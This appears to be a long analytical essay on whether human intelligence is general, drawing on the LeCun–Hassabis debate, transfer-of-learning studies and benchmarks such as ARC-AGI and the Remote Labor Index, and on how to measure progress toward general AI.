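*An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an argument by Tom Cunningham that adding AI researchers brings diminishing returns as long as AI research still needs humans. Amdahl's law gives a similar result. If people must do 10 percent of the work at their old speed, the work as a whole can't go more than 10 times faster, and if they must do 1 percent, it can't go more than 100 times faster. Once the work no longer needs people, this limit disappears, and the time experiments take becomes the main constraint.

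### Organisations as the brake

Outside research, many delays have nothing to do with thinking or experiments. In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that how quickly AI affects the world will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. They still call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research.

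The history of electricity supports them. Power stations opened in the early 1880s, but most American factories gained little from electric motors until the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David attributed the delay to factories designed for steam. Owners at first replaced the steam engine with one big motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. Productivity rose substantially only after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work.

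Hospitals face a similar problem with mammography. The medical news site ecancer reported in January 2026 that AI had reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent in interim results from the Swedish trial. A hospital whose rules require two radiologists to read every scan can't benefit from this until the rules change. Somebody also has to decide who is responsible when the AI misses a cancer.

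This kind of delay, unlike the wait for cancers to appear, can shrink when people have a strong enough reason to change. Competitors can also start without the old arrangements. Anthropic's rapid increase in code suggests that an organisation can reorganise its work within a year or two if its staff want to use AI and nobody has to approve it. Kapoor and his colleagues are therefore most convincing about hospitals, courts and schools, where laws and licences keep newcomers out. Their argument matters much less for mathematics, because a proof doesn't require an organisation to change. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. If they are right, organisations have another reason to be slow, because they can't easily tell when AI's open-ended work is good enough to rely on.

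Yudkowsky imagined an AI that would avoid most of these delays, such as waiting for a hospital committee. It could work out which proteins to build for any purpose and use them to make its own machinery, and he asked why it would still depend on the rest of the economy. But his example assumes that the AI could get its designs right with little testing, whereas GPT-5 needed tens of thousands of tests in a company's laboratory to make one protein more cheaply.

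## Whether human intelligence is general

Chollet regarded human intelligence as specialised for human life, while Yudkowsky thought it could handle a very broad class of problems. In December 2025, two leading AI researchers, Yann LeCun and Google DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis, had much the same disagreement in public.

### The exchange

LeCun began the debate on a podcast, The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025). The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his argument that "there is no such thing as general intelligence", because people use the term for human-level intelligence and humans are highly specialised. He said that people "suck" at chess because they lack the speed and memory to explore many sequences of moves. In *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?*, Sullivan quotes his explanation that people feel general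 because they are general in "all of the problems that we can imagine", but there are many problems they can't imagine.

In a February 2025 talk, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he had already called artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI that matches people across most tasks, "kind of a misnomer" for the same reason.

Hassabis replied on the social network X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, which means competence in all computable environments. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but argued that the brain is approximately a Turing machine, an idealised computer, and so could in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He found it amazing that people had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for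 hunting and gathering. Elon Musk agreed with him.

LeCun replied on X that the disagreement was largely about vocabulary. He accepted that a trained brain with endless pens and paper could compute anything, but said that it would be hopelessly inefficient at most of it. A fuller answer came two months later from Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, which LeCun co-wrote. Its case runs roughly like this:

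1. Evolution adapted human abilities to survival in the physical world.
2. People adapt poorly to many tasks outside that range. Even the best human chess player is weak compared with a program.
3. With limited time, memory and attention, people can handle only a tiny sliver of all possible problems.
4. They feel general only because they can't perceive what they are missing.
5. Human intelligence is therefore specialised.

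Goldfeder and colleagues add that the usual argument for human generality is circular, because people define "general" as whatever humans can do and then use humans as the model of it.

### Tasks that evolution never posed

Evolution prepared the brain for some problems more than others. In a 2019 interview on the AI Podcast, Yann LeCun imagined cutting a baby's optic nerve and reconnecting its million fibres in a random but fixed order. The brain would still receive all the information, but signals from neighbouring points in the world would arrive far apart in the visual cortex, where neurons mostly connect to their neighbours. LeCun was sure the child would never learn to see as well as other people.

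He is probably right. The volunteers who adapted to upside-down goggles had an easier task, because neighbouring points in the image stayed next to each other. But a person can sometimes use reasoning to solve a problem that the visual cortex can't. Neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar brightness, so an engineer could record the scrambled signals, find out which fibres tend to carry similar ones, and write a program that puts them back in order.

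Reading is too recent for humans to have evolved specifically to do it. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and few people could read until recently, yet most children now learn in a few years. In 2010, the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues compared adults who could read with adults who had never learned. Part of the visual cortex responded much more strongly to written words in the readers, including some who had learned as adults. Dehaene thinks reading takes over brain areas that evolved to recognise faces and objects.

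That explanation partly supports both sides. Old brain areas can do a new job, as Hassabis would expect. But people designed writing to suit their own eyes, and nobody would play chess if the rules for moving the pieces filled a thousand-page table. Human inventions are therefore a sample of unfamiliar tasks biased toward those people can do, which weakens Hassabis's point about chess.

Flying is a better test, because air doesn't adjust to the pilot. In a 1954 experiment at the University of Illinois, 20 pilots with no instrument training flew without a view of the horizon. Their sense of balance misled them, and all 20 lost control, after about three minutes on average. A short course then taught nearly all of them to turn back safely by trusting the instruments over their sense of balance, which had evolved for life on the ground.

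Number theory, the study of whole numbers, is further still from hunting and gathering. No one's survival depended on knowing whether there are infinitely many prime numbers, but Euclid proved in the *Elements* more than 2,000 years ago that there are. Mathematicians surely build on evolved abilities such as language and counting, as Goldfeder and colleagues could reply, but abilities that people can reuse for prime numbers are general in the ordinary sense of the word.

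### Counting what a mind cannot do

The claim about a tiny sliver comes from a counting argument. Suppose a doctor decides whether to admit a patient by checking for five symptoms. Each symptom is present or absent, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations. A complete rule assigns yes or no to each combination, so there are 2³² possible rules. With n symptoms, the number of rules is 2^(2^n).

| Symptoms | Possible combinations | Possible yes-or-no rules |
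|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 32 | 4,294,967,296 |
| 6 | 64 | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |

LeCun considered the million fibres of one optic nerve, treating each as either on or off. The fibres can then carry 2^1,000,000 different images, and there are 2^(2^1,000,000) ways of sorting those images into two groups. Brains could carry out almost none of these sortings. If a brain has 10¹⁴ connections and 32 bits describe each one, there are at most 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) different brains. The exponent in that number has 16 digits, while the exponent in the number of sortings has 301,030.

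The arithmetic is right, but it applies equally to any other mind or machine. Even a computer that used every atom in the visible universe as memory would cover almost none of these functions. The count therefore can't show that people are more specialised than an octopus or a chess program. LeCun might welcome this, since he thinks nothing is generally intelligent. But if every possible mind is specialised, the word doesn't distinguish the human mind from any other.

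Most of the missing functions have no pattern, so being unable to learn them matters little in a world with regularities. Many medical checklists give each symptom a number of points, positive or negative, and the answer is yes when the total reaches a cutoff. For five symptoms, only 94,572 of the 4.3 billion possible rules work this way, or about one in 45,000. Most of the others are patternless. A doctor following such a rule might admit a patient with a fever, send the same patient home if they also have a cough, and admit them if they have a rash as well. The only way to state the rule is to list all 32 answers, and with 20 symptoms the list would have more than a million entries. These are the patternless problems of the no free lunch theorem.

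LeCun's more interesting argument is that people may also miss real patterns. Physicists describe a gas by its pressure, volume and temperature and ignore the motion of each molecule. The molecules might be moving in a highly ordered way that people are "just not wired to perceive". Order can look like noise, as an encrypted message does to anyone without the key. But people build instruments to discover things they can't perceive, such as radio waves. Hidden order in a gas would be harmless to ignore unless it affected something measurable, in which case some of the physicists' predictions would fail and they could investigate.

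Proteins are a harder case for Hassabis because they show that there are useful patterns an unaided person can't work out. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the order of the amino acids largely determines the shape. This regularity matters a great deal in medicine, but nobody can look at a chain of several hundred amino acids and work out how it will fold. AlphaFold, a program made by Hassabis's company DeepMind, often can.

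But biologists had known about the protein folding problem for decades without being able to solve it. This counts against the claim that people can't conceive of problems they can't solve.

### Chess and the height of performance

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player of all time, is good at chess only by human standards, because programs that are not particularly hard to write play far better. They also point out that an average educated person can't play like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven.

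These facts concern how well people do a task, not how many tasks they can do. A decathlete is still a generalist despite losing to specialist sprinters in the 100 metres and to specialist throwers in the javelin. Sullivan reports a similar objection from LeCun's critics, who say that people can be generalists without being the best at every task, especially compared with a calculator.

Echolocation shows the same difference. Goldfeder and colleagues give it as an example of something animals do and people can't do at a high level. Some blind people find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes. In 2021, the psychologist Lore Thaler and her colleagues reported teaching the skill to blind and sighted volunteers in ten weeks. People can clearly learn to echolocate, though none of the volunteers could catch a moth in the dark as a bat does.

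Even so, breadth and height are not completely independent, because saying that someone can do a task implies a minimum standard. Nearly everyone can learn to play a legal game of chess, but no one can beat the best program. A high enough standard makes human abilities look narrow. But if the standard is matching the best machine at each task, the human range has been shrinking since the first mechanical calculators, even though people have lost none of their abilities, so the measure mostly tracks the progress of machines.

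### A brain with unlimited paper

Hassabis's argument about Turing machines has the opposite problem, because it makes human abilities look almost unlimited. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to fixed rules. Turing showed in 1936 that a single Turing machine can carry out any computation that any other can. He modelled the machine on a person calculating with pencil and paper, so a person with enough patience and paper could do the same.

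Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that this is obviously true of brains, but they mainly object that real people have limited time, memory and attention. For example, a person who did one simple step a second and never slept would need almost 32 years to carry out a billion steps, which a laptop can do in less than a second.

The property is also too common to explain what is special about brains. A home computer from 1980 would have it with unlimited memory. The Game of Life, in which squares on an endless grid switch on and off according to a few simple rules, has it too.

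Computing something is also different from learning it, because a system that can run any program may not be able to discover that program. The man in Searle's Chinese room runs a program that someone else wrote and learns no Chinese. If Hassabis counts this as learning, his claim is true but very weak. If he means finding the right program from examples, the claim is too strong, because for any real predictor, one can construct a sequence that it fails to predict.

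The argument is more useful if it assumes that people have computers and plenty of paper, rather than unlimited paper. LeCun blamed poor human chess on a lack of memory and speed, and writing and computers supply both. Hassabis was assessing a civilisation with its tools when he gave people credit for the 747, which no one could design alone and from memory. Goldfeder and colleagues judged Carlsen without a computer, so they were assessing a single brain. Clark and Chalmers, who counted Otto's notebook as part of his mind, would presumably count at least some of these tools too.

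### How far one skill carries over to another

If people relied on one general ability, training in one skill might be expected to improve many others. In *Emergence is Overrated*, Kilov (2026) collects evidence that it usually doesn't.

In 1980, the psychologists Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked people how a doctor could destroy a stomach tumour with rays when any ray strong enough to kill the tumour would also kill the healthy tissue in its path. The answer is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. The participants had already read a story about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several mined roads at once. In one experiment, nobody told them the story was relevant, and only 3 of 15 found the answer. In another, the experimenters told participants to use the story, and all of them found the answer.

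A later experiment suggests that noticing a similarity is only part of the difficulty. Students learned to solve a problem about arranging plants in a garden and then had to use the same method to arrange the members of a marching band. Even when the experimenters told them which numbers in the two problems matched, only 50 to 68 percent succeeded.

Experts often do no better outside their specialities, as other studies in Kilov's review show.

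| People | Unfamiliar task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeons | A virtual-reality surgery simulator | Years of practice did not predict their scores, but experience with that simulator did |
| Radiologists | Finding Waldo in a crowded picture | No better than other people |
| Chess experts | Remembering randomly placed chess pieces | Most of their usual advantage disappeared |
| Expert bridge players | Bridge with arbitrary new rules | Found it harder to adapt than novices did |
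| Expert accountants | Applying a tax law that replaced an old one | Struggled more than novices |

Kilov concludes that experts mostly accumulate a huge number of separate patterns, and that they look flexible because they have seen so many variations before. He accepts that ideas carry over in rare cases, such as the inverse square law, which physicists apply to both gravity and electricity. He suggests that AGI could be an "archipelago of experts", millions of specialised modules with few connections between them. He argues that since people call human experts intelligent, they should call such a system generally intelligent too.

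His evidence is good on what one skill adds to another, but much weaker on what a person can learn. Comparing radiologists with other people measures only the effect of training in radiology, not the abilities both groups share, such as understanding a request to find a man in a striped jumper and starting at once. A program that had only learned to read X-rays couldn't do that. The expert bridge players still managed to play a newly invented game.

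Broader training does seem to carry over somewhat to other tasks. In 2018, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined studies of more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of schooling raises IQ by about one to five points. Part of the gain may come from practice at tasks that resemble IQ tests. By contrast, a 2016 review by Monica Melby-Lervåg and colleagues found that computer exercises for working memory improve similar memory tasks but little else.

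The archipelago picture also leaves out how people acquire new skills. A school-leaver can become a surgeon or an accountant, and a surgeon can learn a newly invented operation. A fixed collection of a million modules would be very capable, but it would need a way to build another module to handle a new kind of task. People do this by learning, and the ability to learn can be general even if each skill it produces is narrow.

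### Three meanings of "general"

Much of this dispute comes from using one word for three things. Let p(t, e) be how well someone performs task t after e hours of practice, and let h be the standard that counts as success.

- Breadth of performance is the range of tasks for which p(t, 0) is at least h, which means that the person can do them already.
- Breadth of learning is the range for which p(t, e) reaches h after a realistic amount of practice.
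- Height of performance is the largest value that p(t, e) ever reaches on a particular task.

A newborn baby can do very few things but can learn to do a wide range of them. A chess program plays chess very well but usually can't learn another task. An adult can already do many things and can learn many more, though a specialised machine could do most of them better.

The table sorts the main claims by these meanings.

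| Claim | What it concerns | Response from the other side |
|---|---|---|
| The best human plays chess badly compared with a program | Height | Hassabis accepts that Carlsen's play is not strictly optimal |
| No finite mind can learn more than a sliver of all functions | Breadth of learning across every possible task | Hassabis accepts that finite systems must specialise |
| A brain could compute anything with unlimited time and memory | Breadth without practical limits | LeCun accepts this for a trained brain with pens and paper |
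| People can learn a very wide range of useful things | Breadth of learning in the real world | Goldfeder and colleagues agree, but say the range is one that evolution prepared |

Only the last row contains a substantial disagreement about human beings. People can read, fly by instruments and do number theory, which is evidence against the claim that they adapt well only to tasks they "evolved to address". Goldfeder and colleagues could interpret that phrase broadly enough to include anything built from evolved abilities, but then it would include whatever people turned out to be able to learn, and no evidence could count against the claim.

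They also object that "general in a limited sense" is a contradiction. But in ordinary English, something can be general without covering everything. A general hospital treats most illnesses, and we still call it general even though it can't treat every conceivable one. Human intelligence is general in this everyday sense, mainly because people can learn so much. It is far from universal, and people have only modest ability at many tasks.

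The argument about the word also had little to do with how close the two men thought AI had come. Fortune (2026) reported in January 2026 that both had said at Davos that AI was then well short of human-level intelligence. The difference between performing tasks and learning them is more informative. The Decoder reports that Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini programme, would probably have called its current models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier, but thinks they still can't learn from experience. His description suggests that the range of tasks these models can perform has grown faster than the range they can learn, whereas a human infant can learn far more than it can yet do.

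Even if LeCun and Hassabis agreed on definitions, they still wouldn't know how many useful patterns are like those in protein folding, which people could find only by building a machine to do it. If there are only a few such patterns, human abilities already cover most of what is worth knowing, and a machine with the same breadth would too, but if there are very many, even a machine that matched people at everything would miss most of them.

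## Human breadth or specialised performance as the yardstick for AI

Matching people may be the wrong goal for AI if a machine that matched them at everything could still miss many useful patterns. LeCun and his co-authors want AI researchers to aim for superhuman performance at particular tasks instead. Others keep human breadth as the goal, or judge AI by the paid work it can do. The table lists the latest results for four yardsticks, and 100 percent means something different in each row.

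| Yardstick | What counts as success | Latest published result |
|---|---|---|
| Human cognitive breadth | Matching a well-educated adult in ten mental abilities | 57% (GPT-5, 2025) |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency | Learning new tasks from little experience and built-in knowledge | 100% on ARC-AGI-3 (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) |
| Paid work | Completing freelance projects as well as a professional | 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) |
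| Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence | Quickly learning to outdo people at any task, and to do useful things people can't | None |

### Ten mental abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its list of abilities is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by giving people many kinds of test and finding which scores rise and fall together. Each ability is worth 10 points.

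| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around the available flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a few nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
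| Storing long-term memories | Summarise the ending of a story read yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | List as many uses for a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | Find the flat shape that can't fold into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out a passage in 60 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

A total score can hide a serious weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a system that scores 90 percent overall but zero for storing memories. Such a system would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing all ten scores. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition requires parity across the whole profile, so a very uneven system fails whatever its total.

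*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a different way to combine the scores. An ordinary average lets high scores make up for low ones, whereas a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, is zero if any score is zero. The paper averages the results of a range of such rules, which differ in how much they let high scores offset low ones, and GPT-5's total falls from 57 to about 24 percent. The choice of rule depends on how far strength in one ability can replace strength in another, so neither figure is the correct one.

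Developers use a model's strengths to make up for its weaknesses. For example, a model with no lasting memory can continue yesterday's work if its harness keeps notes. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of generality. That seems too harsh if the notes work as well as a memory would, but the researchers argue that rereading a long record takes a lot of computation and stops working over weeks of work.

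Nobody has published a comparable score for the leading models of late 2026. In August, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Some parts of the scale also could not measure recent progress. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, for example, so a model that proves a famous conjecture would score no higher.

The scale also leaves out most physical skill. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares it with a version of the psychologists' theory that has 16 broad abilities, including smell, touch, the sense of one's own movement and physical coordination. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude these because they want to measure the mind rather than "the quality of its actuators or sensors". Someone who accepts the constitutive claim would reject that division. The choice also greatly affects the score. If five physical abilities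 were added with the same weight as the others, and GPT-5 scored zero on all five, its total would fall to 38 percent.

### Learning from little experience

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence in a machine. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, and could have used the same ability to learn many other things. A developer can instead "buy" skill for a program by writing in the answers or supplying unlimited practice. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns what it knows and experiences into new skills. In slightly simplified notation, his measure is

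I = average over tasks of [ω · θ · Σ p(C) · G / (B + E)].

The terms have the following meanings:

- The tasks belong to a chosen set, which Chollet calls the scope.
- θ (theta) is the level of skill that counts as solving a task, and ω (omega) is the value people place on reaching it.
- C is a curriculum, one possible course of training, and p(C) is its probability. The sum includes only curricula after which the system reaches the required skill, so a learner that sometimes fails gets a lower score.
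- B stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system contains before training.
- E is experience, the share that training supplies. It counts only information that is relevant to the task and new to the system.
- G is generalisation difficulty, the share still missing from the system's initial knowledge and the simplest program that handles all the training situations.

Chollet measures these shares by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program. The table compares three systems that reach the same skill at a hypothetical task whose solution takes 100 bits to describe.

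| System | Priors (B) | Experience (E) | Difficulty (G) | G / (B + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Slow learner | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Program with most of the solution built in | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.11 |

The slow learner has more experience because it needs to see the same lesson several times, and information it failed to absorb counts again each time the lesson is repeated. The third system gets a low score because its developer did most of the work.

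The measure fits the intuition that a student who learns quickly is brighter than one who takes longer to reach the same grade. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, accepts efficient learning as one sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence is only that. An experienced doctor's knowledge, for example, is valuable however long it took to acquire.

In 2019, Chollet still thought that human intelligence was specialised. He compared it to physical fitness, since a fit person can run, swim and climb but would not survive on Venus. He nevertheless wanted to compare AI with people, because any measure needs a set of tasks and human tasks are the only set that researchers can currently assess meaningfully. He therefore rejected Legg and Hutter's attempt to rank all minds on one absolute scale, but he did not regard human ability as an upper limit.

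### The ARC tests

Since no one can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, Chollet designed a practical test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows an average of about three pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, a hidden rule, such as completing a symmetrical pattern, turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right.

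Chollet tried to keep the priors equal by using only ideas that people seem to have from infancy, such as objects, small numbers, simple geometry and the pursuit of goals. Every puzzle was different, and he kept some private, so that developers could not prepare for them.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people took ARC-AGI-1 and scored 97 and 98 percent. For the harder ARC-AGI-2, each puzzle had to be solved by at least two people without training. A forum post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, notes that ARC Prize also lists an average human score of 60 percent, though it isn't clear which puzzles this covers. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 percent on ARC-AGI-2, according to the ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes.

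The third test is the set of puzzle games in which scores depended so much on the harness. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines the score for a level as (h/a)², where a is the number of actions the AI took and h is roughly the median number among people who finished the level. An AI that takes twice as many actions as people scores 25 percent, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1 percent. Later levels count for more, and an AI can gain only a little by beating the human figure.

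At the launch in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the leading models, with 0.5 percent. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100 percent in the more favourable harness. ARC Prize reports that its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had already used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels.

The human baseline of 100 percent describes people who succeeded, not the average member of the public. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize could include it if only two of them finished. The larger study in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* involved 458 people. A forum user, momom2, fairly objects that the baseline ignores the people who failed and that the cap on scores hides superhuman performance. A stricter baseline would have made the early models' failure look less dramatic, but it would not have changed how quickly later models improved.

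More seriously, the test counts only experience within the game, whereas Chollet's formula also counts what a system knows beforehand. These models had already learned from an immense amount of text, and some had probably learned about the tests themselves. ARC Prize found that Google's Gemini 3 used the right numbers for the colours in ARC puzzles, although the instructions didn't mention this numbering. Perfect scores therefore show that a model can learn a new game in very few moves, but not that it learns as efficiently as a person by Chollet's formula.

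The score also leaves out the cost of computing. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy on ARC tests differed more than 1,000-fold in efficiency. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game plus $5 for each one they completed.

Solving a puzzle once may not require a lasting skill, so *PotARCin* (2026) tests whether models can infer a rule from one puzzle and apply it to closely related ones. ARC Prize does not call GPT-6 Astra an AGI, because ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

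### Paid projects

An employer may care less about how a system learned than about whether it can do the work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI can complete 240 real freelance projects in fields such as game development, architecture and video animation. The AI receives the client's brief and files. Human judges compare its work with what a professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects in which they judge the AI's version to be at least as good.

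The best agent scored 2.5 percent in October 2025. Anthropic's "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" (November 2026) reports 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the score of GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. A score of 100 percent would be far beyond any individual freelancer, because each of the 240 projects came from someone who specialised in that kind of work.

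The index is a much more direct measure of economic usefulness than the puzzles, but it leaves out physical jobs and remote work that depends on talking to the client or managing a team. A finished project is also only part of a job, since an architect, for example, has to find clients, visit sites and take responsibility for mistakes.

Economic value does not imply breadth either. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone earns billions of dollars without being generally intelligent. A collection of narrow programs could do well on the index if each handled one kind of project, and customers might not mind that each program was narrow.

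### Speed of adaptation

Goldfeder and colleagues propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence as a replacement for AGI. Such a system could learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and could also learn useful tasks beyond human ability. They would measure it by how fast it acquires new skills. Their proposal resembles Chollet's, but they don't want to use human performance as the benchmark, because the best systems may work differently from us and on different problems.

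They argue that a good goal must be achievable, consistent with its own name and measurable. They think performance-based definitions fail the last test because the list of tasks to check keeps growing, and that measuring learning speed would avoid this problem.

But someone still has to choose the tasks on which to measure speed. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that they have not defined which tasks have utility. They mention economic value and social agreement as possible criteria and consider the choice largely separate from their argument, but the measurement depends on it. Suppose one system can learn to design profitable advertisements in a day but needs a year to learn to care for people with dementia, and another has the opposite strengths. Which one is ahead depends on whether utility means revenue or what citizens consider important.

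Learning speed also depends on the unit used to measure it. AlphaGo Zero learned Go in little time but needed many games to do so, and all that practice would lower its score on Chollet's measure.

No one has published a score on this yardstick, but clearly no current system meets the definition, because it includes every human task. Figure's robots, for example, still can't reliably make a bed in an unfamiliar home.

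### Proteins and laundry

Goldfeder and colleagues argue for specialised AI with the slogan that the AI that folds proteins should not also fold laundry. Their best example is AlphaFold. Its designers built the network around what they knew about proteins and trained it on known protein structures. In a 2020 contest, many of its predictions were about as accurate as laboratory measurements, a level no general-purpose AI of the time could approach.

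They also argue that tasks can interfere when one network learns them together, which researchers call negative transfer. For example, suppose a model has only one adjustable number, w, and its error is (w − 1)² on laundry and (w + 1)² on proteins. Two separate models can each reach zero error, one with w = 1 and the other with w = −1. A single model for both tasks has a total error of 2w² + 2, which is lowest at w = 0, where its error is 1 on each task.

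The problem disappears if the model has a second number, v, and a signal for which task it is doing. It can then use w + v for laundry and w − v for proteins. With w = 0 and v = 1, both errors are zero. Interference in this example comes from having too few numbers and not distinguishing the tasks, so breadth does not inevitably cause it.

Learning tasks together can also help when they have something in common. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, the Toyota Research Institute (2025) trained robot models on many tasks, then trained them further on one task at a time. It compared them with models trained only on that task, across 1,800 trials with real robots and more than 47,000 in simulation. The broadly trained models generally succeeded more often and coped better with changed conditions, and they could learn new tasks with about a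 third to a fifth as much data.

This is strong evidence for broad training, but not for a generalist that never specialises, because the advantage was most consistent after further training on a single task. All the tasks involved moving objects with robot arms, and nobody has shown that this kind of practice improves predictions about proteins, for example.

In competitive programming, a general model has outperformed a specialised one. OpenAI adapted its o1 model for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, and gave it strategies people had designed for the contest. It finished around the middle of the field. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that o3, a later general model, reached a gold-medal score on the same problems without those strategies.

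Mathematics followed a similar course. In 2024, AlphaProof, which DeepMind built for mathematics, reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but it needed up to three days for some problems. A year later, an advanced version of Gemini, a general model, earned a gold-medal score within the contest's time limit.

These comparisons don't settle the matter, because the general models were newer and Google had given Gemini extra training in mathematics. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that more computing power tends to beat hand-built expertise, and claim only that a system of a given size does better if it specialises in one task. That is plausible for proteins, where training on general text probably helps little, but much less so for programming, where a model has to interpret what people want the program to do.

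They also concede that a generalist could match a specialist if it specialises internally. Some large language models do something similar by sending each piece of text to only a few parts of the network. The concession removes most of the disagreement about what is possible. The slogan then becomes a claim about efficiency, since maintaining knowledge of proteins in a machine that only folds towels could be wasteful.

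A generalist that specialises on demand would further reduce the conflict between breadth and specialised performance. A company could train one broad model, copy it, and train one copy to work on proteins and another to do laundry. A general agent could also run AlphaFold as a tool, as a biologist does. Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence seems to require something like this, because a system that can learn any human task can learn very broadly, even if each copy ends up with a narrow job.

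Some choice between breadth and specialisation remains. A small specialist is cheaper to run and can react faster. But a household robot needs some abilities at once. While it folds the laundry, it should notice a smell of burning or understand that a jumper belongs to a guest, and it can't stop to train for each surprise. Even a specialist therefore needs considerable breadth in a messy environment.

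### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the single scale on which all four yardsticks tempt people to rank humans and AI systems, with narrow AI at the bottom, humans in the middle and superintelligence at the top. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and they consider it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. They see no neutral way to combine so many kinds of goal and environment into one number.

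Suppose a model scores 9 for writing and 2 for understanding a cluttered room, while a person scores 6 for each. With equal weights, the person has the higher average, 6 to 5.5. If writing counts three times as much, the model does, 7.25 to 6. Changing the weights can reverse the ranking unless one of them is better at everything.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human patterns of ability "familiar intelligence" and expect AI to have "strange intelligence". A strange intelligence can be superhuman at some tasks and make mistakes at others that few people would make. Their example is image-recognition programs, which usually identify objects well but can mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle after someone alters the picture in ways that people can't see. Critics have often taken such mistakes as proof that the programs understand nothing.

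Chilson and Schwitzgebel answer that people also make absurd mistakes, such as seeing two equal lines as different lengths in an optical illusion, and nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence. They cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and his colleagues, who found that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people don't notice. The programs use a different method from ours, so they make different mistakes.

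The same reasoning applies to successes. An IQ test may indicate a person's wider abilities because those abilities tend to go together in people, but a machine could do well on the test without having them. Testers need to look at many different tasks to judge breadth, since neither an absurd error nor a high score is enough to show whether a machine has broad ability.

Single scores are still useful for some comparisons. Hendrycks and colleagues cite research that found many abilities of language models rising together as developers used more computing power for training. A combined score can therefore be a good guide to which of two similar models is stronger, but it is much less useful for comparing a model with a person, whose abilities have a different pattern. An unusual pattern of abilities also doesn't excuse errors in practice. A hospital has good reason to reject a program that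 sometimes confuses two drugs, even if the program is excellent at everything else.

### Which yardstick for which purpose

For forecasting AI's effect on jobs, the Remote Labor Index is the best starting point of the four, because it compares complete pieces of work by AI with work that clients accepted. A forecaster would also need to know how much the AI costs, how often someone must correct it, and which parts of a job the index's projects leave out. Physical jobs need separate evidence from robots. Hendrycks and colleagues say their measure does not directly predict automation.

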